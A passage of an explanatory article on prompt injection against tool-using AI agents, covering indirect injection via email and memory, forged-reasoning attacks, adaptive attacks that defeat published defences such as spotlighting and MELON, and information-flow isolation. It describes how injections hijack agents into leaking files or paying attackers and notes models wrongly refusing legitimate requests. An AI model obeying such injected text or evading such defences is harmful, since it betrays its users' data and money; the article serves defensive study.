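# Prompt injection through tools, memory, code execution and external actions, and how to keep untrusted content isolated

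## Agents, tools and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker puts a passage where the model will read it, and the model follows the passage as if it were an instruction from the user or the software's developer. If the software only answers questions, the damage is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer, but it can be far greater if the model can also search a mailbox, keep notes from one day to the next, run programs or pay bills.

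### The context and the agent loop

A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a single sequence of text, its context. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and any documents the software has fetched. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which take in different kinds of input through separate interfaces. In a context, only separators mark where one kind of input ends and the next begins.

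Role tags are among those separators, and they mark where a passage comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) distinguishes five standard roles: system (the developer's instructions), user, the model's own reasoning, assistant (the reply that the user sees) and tool output. The tags are in the same sequence as everything else, and when a passage's style conflicts with its tag, a model may follow the style.

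An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools and read the results. Willison (2025) adds in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that the loop serves a goal and therefore has a stopping condition. A tool is an operation that the developer makes available, such as "read the inbox" or "look up a supplier", with a description of what it does and what details it needs. The model cannot carry out the operation itself. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model emits a structured request (the tool call), ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

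A small company might use an agent of this kind to handle its invoices. The agent reads the company's email, stores details about suppliers, runs code on spreadsheets and makes payments. When the bookkeeper asks it to deal with the new invoices, the program puts the developer's instructions and the bookkeeper's request into a context, and the model responds with a call to the email tool. The program fetches the new messages, appends them to the context as tool output and runs the model again. This time the model may call a tool to look up a supplier's record, and on the next pass it may call one to run a calculation. The cycle continues until the model writes a reply to the bookkeeper instead of another tool call. Wang and colleagues describe the same loop with two optional steps, a search of a document store and written reasoning before the call.

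After the first pass, the context contains text that nobody at the company wrote. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the developer or the user may have written, such as web pages, emails and most tool results. Even an invoice from an honest supplier is untrusted, because the program that fetches it cannot determine in advance whether the supplier is honest.

### Memory, code and side effects

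A context normally lasts for one task. Willison notes that the earlier steps of the conversation act as short-term memory during the task, and that developers can provide long-term memory through extra tools. One tool writes a note to storage, and another copies it into a new context days or months later. This persistent memory lets the invoice assistant recall a supplier's bank account and usual payment terms without asking the bookkeeper again.

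A code interpreter is a tool that takes a program as input. The model writes the program, the surrounding software runs it, and the output returns to the context. Some of these tools, such as a command line, run inside the developer's own application, while others run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic offers both kinds. The invoice assistant uses its interpreter to add up a supplier's statement and compare it with the company's orders. Unlike a tool that can only read email, a code interpreter can do whatever its environment permits a program to do.

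A sink is a tool call whose effect leaves the system or is hard to undo, such as sending an email or making a payment. Tools that appear only to read can also be sinks. Fetching a web page sends its address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain a customer's name or a password. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) point out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can use such read operations, including search queries, to send information out of the system.

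### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so again when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He traced the weakness to developers' practice of joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string.

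Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the term "prompt injection" as early as 13 May 2022. Preamble, an AI security company, says it privately reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May, in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

These early cases were direct injections, in which the attacker types text into the application to target the developer's instructions. In the same month, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot began using GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People wrote posts that made the bot abandon its task, and some got it to reveal its developers' instructions.

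Greshake and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect injection, in which an attacker plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it while working for somebody else, without ever using the application themselves. The user makes an innocent request and is often the victim. For instance, a job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

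Greshake and colleagues tested prompt injection on a mock assistant that could search the web, open addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email got the model to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, where other assistants might read it and do the same. In another, the model saved part of an injected text in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then followed the injected text again. The text only made the assistant talk like a pirate, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the payload being harmless.

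The mock tools returned prepared content and never touched real systems, so these demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed. The group also tested real products. Instructions in a web page's hidden comments steered Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. Injections into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked less well. They depended heavily on the surrounding text and were much less effective inside larger applications.

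Direct and indirect prompt injection can be hard to tell apart. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a website adds hidden text to whatever a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the snippet into a chatbot, the attacker's words arrive tagged as user input. For an agent with tools, the indirect form matters most because the agent's ordinary work is reading what strangers have written.

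Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, the attempt to get a model to produce material that its maker trained it to refuse, though people often confuse the two. *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application, possible only when the application combines trusted and untrusted text. A model that refused every dangerous question could still forward a user's email to an attacker, because forwarding email is an acceptable act for an assistant and becomes harmful only when the wrong person asks for it.

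An attacker can combine jailbreaking with prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues put jailbreak text inside an injection to make Bing Chat give false summaries. They found that the chatbot would follow a jailbreak from a web page but ended the session when a user typed one. Usage of the two terms also varies. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, file jailbreaking under prompt injection.

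### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's username between two quotation marks. A visitor can then enter a "name" that contains a closing quotation mark followed by a command to delete a table. The database receives the whole query as one string, so it runs the second half of the name as code and deletes the table.

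Databases prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database treats the query as code and the name as a value, whatever characters the name contains. In his first post on prompt injection, Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader told him that OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that text in the input field could still override the instructions. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that separating the two looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

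Putting instructions and untrusted content in separate fields makes little difference if both end up in one context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that comparing the two had become dangerous because databases and language models process input differently. A database engine handles instructions and data by different processes, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model handles both by predicting the next token, and has no such boundary to enforce. Security staff who think of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection may therefore expect a complete fix, and David C thinks there is a good chance that none will come.

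A second difference is that some tasks require the assistant to act on what it reads. A database only needs to look up a username, but an invoice has to influence what the assistant does, because it states an amount, a due date and an account, often as a request to pay. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, meaning that the agent has permission to decide its actions partly from what it finds along the way. In these tasks, a legitimate request can be the same kind of sentence as an attack.

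### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, to a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. In this problem, someone who lacks certain permissions gets a program that has them, the confused deputy, to use them on his behalf.

Hardy's example came from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers who used the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer learned the name of the billing file and gave that. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

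According to Hardy, the accident happened because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the company that had licensed it, and could not keep the two separate. It used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence.

An agent is in much the same position. A stranger who emails the invoice assistant cannot access the company's bank account, but the assistant can. If the email gets the model to request a payment, the bank receives valid credentials from a genuine customer, and its check succeeds just as Tymshare's did. The assistant's risk can also develop as the compiler's did. The code that fetches email may have been harmless while the assistant only wrote summaries, but it becomes a hazard when a developer connects the payment tool, even though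 the code itself has not changed.

A single input, a file name, misled the compiler, whereas any sentence in a language model's context can mislead it, so David C calls the model "inherently confusable". He measures the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

If an attacker posing as a supplier sends the invoice assistant a hostile email, the possible damage depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only read and summarise, the email can make it misstate an invoice or leave one out, but no money moves unless the bookkeeper acts on the false summary. If it can also search and send mail, the email can make it find confidential messages and forward them to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, imagines such an email, which also has the assistant delete the evidence. If the assistant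 has memory, the effect can outlast the task. The model may save the attacker's account number under the supplier's name and, weeks later, retrieve it as an ordinary record when a real invoice arrives. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls such memory "silently authoritative". With a code interpreter, the email can make the assistant do things for which it has no dedicated tool, such as running a program that alters figures in every spreadsheet within its reach or, if it has a network connection, sends the files away. If the assistant can make payments, it can send money to the attacker during the same run of the loop that read the email, before the bookkeeper has seen anything.

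## What gives a piece of text authority over a model

The invoice assistant should act on "pay the new invoices" when the bookkeeper types it, but not when it appears in a supplier's email. Since the words are the same in both cases, their authority must depend on whom the model treats as the speaker, what the surrounding software lets the agent do, and what the agent already has on record as true.

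An agent's authority state has three parts. This is a working definition, not a standard one. Perceived source means the passages in the context that the model treats as instructions. Held permissions are the tools, accounts and files the agent can use. Stored trust is whatever the agent has saved and will later treat as reliable.

Untrusted content can change a text's perceived source, the trust stored in memory, and an agent's permissions. An email that passes for a request from the bookkeeper changes the perceived source, and a false account number saved under a supplier's name changes the stored trust. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security described attacks where an agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In other attacks, a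 list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained every command the attack needed.

Permissions and stored trust are ordinary data that a developer can inspect and lock. No setting directly controls perceived source, because it exists only in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Yet permissions and stored trust often depend on perceived source to work. A model that mistakes a stranger's sentence for the bookkeeper's becomes a confused deputy, using its permissions on the stranger's behalf. Even a warning label stored beside a memory is only more text that the model has to interpret.

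### Measuring who the model takes to be speaking

Developers intend a text's role to determine its authority over the model. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. Role tags in the context are supposed to show the model which role each piece of text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* used an instrument called a role probe to test whether models actually rely on these tags.

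A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token, and predicts some property of that token. Training one on normal conversations would not have answered the question. Text in user tags also sounds like a user, so the classifier could have learned to detect either the tag or the style. The researchers therefore took passages of web text that had nothing to do with chat and wrapped each passage in all five role tags in turn. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only what tags do to the activations. For each token *t* with activations *h*, the probe outputs a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability that the token belongs to the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought, its CoTness:

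CoTness(*t*) = P(CoT | *h*)

Userness and Toolness are the matching probabilities for the user and tool roles.

They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, processed by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3% and the replies 5%. With all the tags removed, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, but it also responded to style. The model therefore seems to encode tags and style in the same internal features, and style had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

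The important case for agents is a tool result that contains a sentence written like a user's message. The researchers took 200 real conversations, put the users' messages inside tool tags, and measured four models. Average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. In one model, changing the tag lowered Userness only from 99.7% to 87.6%.

Position in the context also matters. The later text appears, the lower it scores as system text, and inserting system tags did not change this. This could explain why instructions near the end of a long system prompt have less priority.

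### Forged reasoning

If models identify their own reasoning by its style, an attacker should be able to forge it. The researchers built such an attack. A second language model writes a passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and concludes that the attacker's request is allowed. The attacker then places the passage in a message or a web page.

In the agent test, the target model had a command line and a local file of secrets, and its task was to summarise a web page. The page contained either a fake user command to upload the file or the same command with forged reasoning added. The plain command succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With the forged reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model.

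The forgeries also worked in ordinary chat. On a set of 313 harmful requests, standard attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 family. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since forgeries that justified a request with an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

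The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When another model rephrased them, keeping each argument but removing the target's characteristic phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%. Average CoTness, measured with the probes, also fell, from 79% for the original forgeries to 29% for the rephrased ones. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%, lower than the original forgeries.

Users have no uniform style to remove, so to study ordinary agent injections, the researchers placed one fixed command inside 212 templates, some of which stated that the following text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, they compared the command's Userness with the outcome. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. The attacker's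 claim alone had moved the text into the region of the model's activations that belongs to genuine user messages.

The rephrasing test is the stronger evidence that style causes the failure, because it changed the style but kept the argument. The rise from 2% to 70% is a correlation, although it persisted when the researchers controlled for the role each template declared. They probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may represent roles differently.

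The researchers infer from these results that when a model resists injection, it is usually recognising a familiar attack, not identifying where the text came from. The gap between plain commands and forged reasoning is consistent with this. This kind of resistance also leads to mistaken refusals, since a model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse a legitimate one, such as a request from a bookkeeper.

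### Marking the text and training the model

The simplest defences add more cues to the context. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and instructs the model to treat them differently. Some marking schemes repeat the signal throughout a passage so that the model does not rely on a single tag at the start. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that an injection is not the last thing the model reads. Neither method requires retraining, but the model may still follow the attacker's text because it is in the same context as the added cues.

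Adding a warning to a prompt may also make a model more suspicious without making it more discerning. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects for harmful requests. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. From the share of unsafe requests that a model refused (*H*) and the share of safe requests that it wrongly refused (*FA*), they calculated

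*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

where *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A higher *d′* means that the model is better at telling unsafe from safe requests, and a lower *c* means that it refuses more of everything. Leaving aside the variation due to other factors, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in *c* and 8% of the variation in *d′*. Clearer prompts increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination. The study measured refusals, not prompt injections, and it tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so it is indirect evidence about marking.

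Training aims to change how the model responds to the cues it already has. Wallace and colleagues proposed instruction hierarchy training in 2024. In this method, developers train a model on conflicting instructions from different roles and reward it for obeying the higher-ranking role. Later studies found that models trained this way still often fail to respect the hierarchy. In some of these studies, swapping instructions between roles did not change the output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* also cites work in which fine-tuning taught models a shortcut based on position instead of an understanding of roles.

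StruQ, short for "structured queries", uses software to put the developer's instruction in one field and the data in another. It then trains the model on examples with commands planted in the data field, where the correct response follows the original instruction and ignores the planted one. SecAlign uses preference training for the same purpose. Each example pairs a response that completes the user's task with one that follows the injection, and training makes the first more likely than the second. Meta SecAlign applies the method to a larger model meant for general use, including work with tools.

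ASIDE (Zverev et al., 2025) changes the model's architecture. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In most models, a word has the same embedding wherever it came from. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so the word "pay" has one embedding when it comes from the bookkeeper and another when it comes from an email. Software selects which tokens to rotate, and an attacker cannot undo the rotation by changing the wording. But later layers still combine all the tokens, and training still determines how much the rotation affects the model's behavior. Role probes could test whether this design separates the roles inside the model or only adds another cue that style can outweigh.

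### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of known injections, but a real attacker can study the defence and revise the attack after each attempt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by their effect on the defended model, and uses the most promising ones to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model modifies the best candidates. In the reinforcement learning version, the scores are used to update the attacking model's weights. A third version uses gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the output, but the researchers found it unreliable for text. They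 also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defended models by hand.

Ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
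| StruQ | Training teaches the model to ignore commands in the data field | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training favours the user's task over the injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A detector model must repeat a secret key despite the untrusted text | Every case tested |
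| MELON | A second run with a different request exposes tool calls caused by the untrusted text | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Against fixed attacks, by contrast, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat them at least 96% of the time.

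The wording of the successful attacks shows why the defences failed. Against prompt sandwiching, one attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as this defence does, gave the agent more reason to take that step. Most of the successful attacks on the training-based defences imitated system instructions, as the role probes would predict. One attack on a classifier resembled a routine office policy requiring staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A classifier that blocked that sentence would also have to block many genuine policies.

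MELON runs the agent once normally and once with a harmless request to summarise the tool results, then flags any tool call that occurs in both runs. It failed because an attacker who knows this can write an injection that tells the model to do nothing if it is only summarising.

Human attackers did better than the automated methods. In a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

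These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers did not test them all the same way. For StruQ, success meant making the model print a chosen phrase, which is much less serious than an unauthorised payment. The researchers also deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power and, for the classifiers, a confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who sends one email to the invoice assistant has neither. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers can still stop unsophisticated attacks, but they show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test does not make a defence safe against someone who keeps trying.

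### How robust current models are

Developers now publish injection results for their own models, and some of the tests include adaptive attackers. Attack success rates are far lower than they were a few years ago. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an early benchmark of 1,054 cases in which injections hijacked a GPT-4 agent about one time in four.

In OpenAI's recent results, indirect injection consistently succeeds more often than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks in an August 2026 update. OpenAI generated those attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sibling model Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In October, OpenAI reported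 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so roughly one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

The success rate of prompt injection against Anthropic's models varies widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) reports coding tests with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario, in which the attack success rate was 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 in June, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

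The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have successfully attacked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its scenarios are long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. If PromptArmor is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists the other public tests but is still vulnerable in a more realistic one.

All of these percentages will soon be out of date because models change quickly. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the system card of Fable 5's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and that card has its own section on injection in agents.

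A success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each hostile email independently has a 2.87% chance of success, the figure implied by GPT-6 Sol's score, the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − 0.9713ⁿ, which is about 25% for ten emails and 95% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 results show. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attempts would have reached 98% after 20 tries, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Attacks must succeed early in some scenarios and fail repeatedly in others, so an attacker who can find the weak scenarios will succeed more often than average.

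TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in its test environments, not estimates of the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how many hostile texts an agent reads, how skilled the people who write them are, and what the agent can do.

### Whether a model can guarantee the boundary

Many security researchers argue that better training will never turn these low rates into a guarantee. Their first premise, which Fogel also stresses, is that the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

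Any evidence the model has about where a passage came from must be in the sequence, as tags, position and wording. ASIDE adds to this evidence by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, but it does not give untrusted text a separate path through the model.

The next premise is that the attacker controls some of the evidence and that the model responds to it. Software can strip counterfeit role tags from an email before the model reads it, but it can't remove style, because every sentence has one. Style also outweighed genuine tags in the role probes.

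The last premise is that training determines how much weight the model gives to each kind of evidence, and nobody can check the result for every possible passage. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different passages just 20 tokens long, and testing covers a tiny fraction of them. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

If these premises hold, nobody can guarantee that a model will never mistake untrusted text for an instruction. A model reading a single sequence may still be able to keep the boundary, because the software tags each passage with its true source and can prevent attackers from forging the tags. A model that ignored everything inside tool tags would keep the boundary perfectly, but it would be useless to the bookkeeper, who needs invoices to determine the size of a payment without deciding whether to make one.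 Telling those two kinds of influence apart depends on what the text means.

A theorem about a related problem shows why rules about meaning are harder to enforce. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies guards, programs that inspect a model's outputs and block some of them. It calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that could produce any finite text, the paper proves that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always correctly decides whether a text is forbidden.

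If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, it can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, any exact guard can be used to build such an algorithm. Given a text, a program searches through prompts and random seeds until it finds a combination that makes the model produce that text. It then submits the prompt and the text to the guard, whose verdict settles whether the text is forbidden. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a rule against programs that do something harmful when they run is not, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts.

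The theorem is about guards on outputs, so it applies to role boundaries only by analogy. It is also compatible with the main reply to the argument, which is that failures may become rare enough to tolerate. Amer and colleagues point out that infinitely many errors can coexist with a very low average error rate, because the misjudged texts may almost never occur. Recent figures give this reply some support. In most published tests, indirect attacks now fail far more often than they succeed, and none succeeded in Opus 4.6's restricted coding environment. An architecture that made the true source of a text harder to override could reduce attack success rates further.

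Averages are hard to rely on because attackers do not choose their texts at random. They look for inputs on which a model fails, and once they find one they can send it to every company that uses the same model. A rate measured against earlier attacks may be a poor guide to how a defence will handle a text written to defeat it, as was the case for the twelve defences.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on the agent's tools. Failing on one hostile email in 35 may be tolerable for an assistant that only writes summaries, but it would be reckless for one that can pay invoices without approval. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies defined by meaning specify a tolerated error rate, along with the conditions of use and the adversary it assumes. They also show that a monitor that observes every action and can stop any of them can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions,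 without judging the text that prompted them.

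## What isolation means and when it can be proved

A monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, but a developer still has to know which ban would isolate untrusted content. Such content is isolated if it can supply data for a task without changing whom the agent obeys or what the agent may do. Proving isolation requires a definition that covers every possible run, including those in which the model follows all of an attacker's instructions.

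### Secrecy, integrity and two kinds of flow

Secrecy limits what an attacker can learn, and integrity limits what an attacker can cause. If a hostile email gets the invoice assistant to send its supplier list to a stranger, secrecy is broken. If the email gets the assistant to pay the same bill twice, integrity is broken, even if the attacker learns nothing.

An agent's integrity depends on which actions it takes and on the details of those actions. Control-flow isolation means that untrusted content cannot determine the actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a graphical interface, describes a planner that fixes which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow isolation means that untrusted content cannot determine the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch of the plan runs.

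An agent can have control-flow isolation without data-flow isolation. Suppose the invoice assistant commits to a plan before it reads any mail: open the newest invoice, extract the payee and amount, and pay. Nothing in the invoice can add a step, but the invoice still determines who receives the money. *SPA* (2026) identifies this weakness in designs that plan first, and adds that a fixed plan can disclose confidential information through a tool's arguments.

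Developers sometimes accept the weakness. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), an isolated model summarises some emails and the agent sends the summary. This satisfies the policy on trusted actions because no untrusted text influenced the decision to send a message, but an attacker can still corrupt the summary. A stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but then the agent could not send any summary of untrusted mail.

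An attacker can also exploit a plan's branches. If the plan includes a harmful path for some legitimate purpose, the attacker can change what the agent sees on a web page so that the agent takes that path. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering. The agent still takes only actions in the approved plan, but the attacker determines which branch it follows.

Neither kind of flow requires an instruction. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that retrieves news and puts it in an email. A false story or phishing link in the news reaches the recipient without any command to the agent, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

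Secrecy can also fail even when every action matches the user's request. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. The agent does both, but the report includes sensitive data the agent read while debugging.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the classical definition of secrecy, noninterference, in 1982. It divides a system's inputs into secret and public and specifies an observer. The system has noninterference if what the observer sees never depends on the secret inputs.

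For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, the public inputs include whatever the attacker sends, and the attacker is the observer. Let Act(*r*) be the attacker's content that the agent reads in run *r*, and Obs(*r*) what the attacker sees of that run, such as messages sent to the attacker's address. Noninterference then requires, for all runs *r*₁ and *r*₂,

Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) ⟹ Obs(*r*₁) = Obs(*r*₂)

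The definition compares two runs because one run cannot show whether an output depends on a particular input. An outgoing email that reads "Thursday at ten" might disclose the user's calendar, or it might be a fixed phrase. To find out, a tester has to change the calendar, send the agent the same content again and see whether the email changes.

The matching definition of integrity, which goes back to Kenneth Biba's work in 1977, reverses the roles, so untrusted inputs must not influence trusted outputs.

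Useful agents violate both definitions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. Anyone, including an attacker, can send a request and get an answer that depends on the user's data. The user wants this disclosure, but it violates noninterference. The invoice assistant violates the integrity version whenever it pays the amount printed on an invoice.

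Noninterference is still useful for software that tracks where values came from. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label that records whether it is secret or untrusted. They proved that a result with a given label depends only on inputs with that label or a lower one. A payment computed from an invoice is therefore labelled untrusted, and the payment tool can reject it. To let the payment through, the program must endorse the value by relabelling it as trusted at a visible point in the code.

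A language model's output is partly random, so the theorem compares probability distributions instead of single outputs. It also permits hidden data to affect whether the program finishes, as most such guarantees do. Garby and colleagues bound the resulting leak. For two starting points that differ only in hidden data,

Δ ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

where Δ is the statistical distance between the two distributions of visible results, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities that the program never finishes. If each probability is 2%, the distributions differ by at most 0.02, and if the program always finishes, they are identical.

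### Declassification

Declassification weakens noninterference by letting the system release information that a policy permits. Endorsement is its counterpart for integrity. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), earlier research classifies release policies by what information is released, who may release it, and when and where in the system the release happens.

In an agent, a declassifier is trusted code. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model proposes a value, and the declassifier checks it and converts it into a narrow type, such as a time interval or a file path. The result is valid for only one destination. Free text cannot be declassified this way, even if it looks reasonable, because nobody can list in advance what it might contain.

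A developer has to write these rules for each task. *MNC* (2026) considers a scheduling agent that knows why a user is unavailable, while the agent coordinating the meeting needs only a time that works. To release a time and keep the reason private, the developer must supply a finite set of possible messages, a test of whether a message is sufficient for the task and a model of how much each message reveals. If no message passes the test, the software can withhold an answer or ask the user. Writing these rules may be reasonable for a service that only schedules meetings, but a general assistant gets a new task with every request and would need new rules each time.

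Dongol's second objection is that a release policy describes what an agent may disclose but doesn't describe what an injection adds. If the policy lets the assistant send the calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, the developer still has to work out whether an attacker gains anything when the model follows a hidden instruction.

### Relative security

Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, answers that question by comparing the agent with a version of itself that cannot fall for injections. The method comes from research on processors. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, and the Spectre attacks showed that these guesses can leak secrets. In 2024, Dongol and others proposed calling a program relatively secure if it leaks nothing more with guessing than it would when run in order.

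The version for agents applies to plan-then-execute designs. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. The plan is a list of commands to read data, call tools, compute, branch or start a fresh model session. A runtime monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

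The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor as the real agent, but its model treats untrusted content only as data and never obeys it. In the real agent, the attacker decides which passages the model treats as instructions and when the model obeys them. This assumes the worst possible model, so a security proof doesn't require an estimate of how often an actual model resists injection.

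A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content but sees different results:

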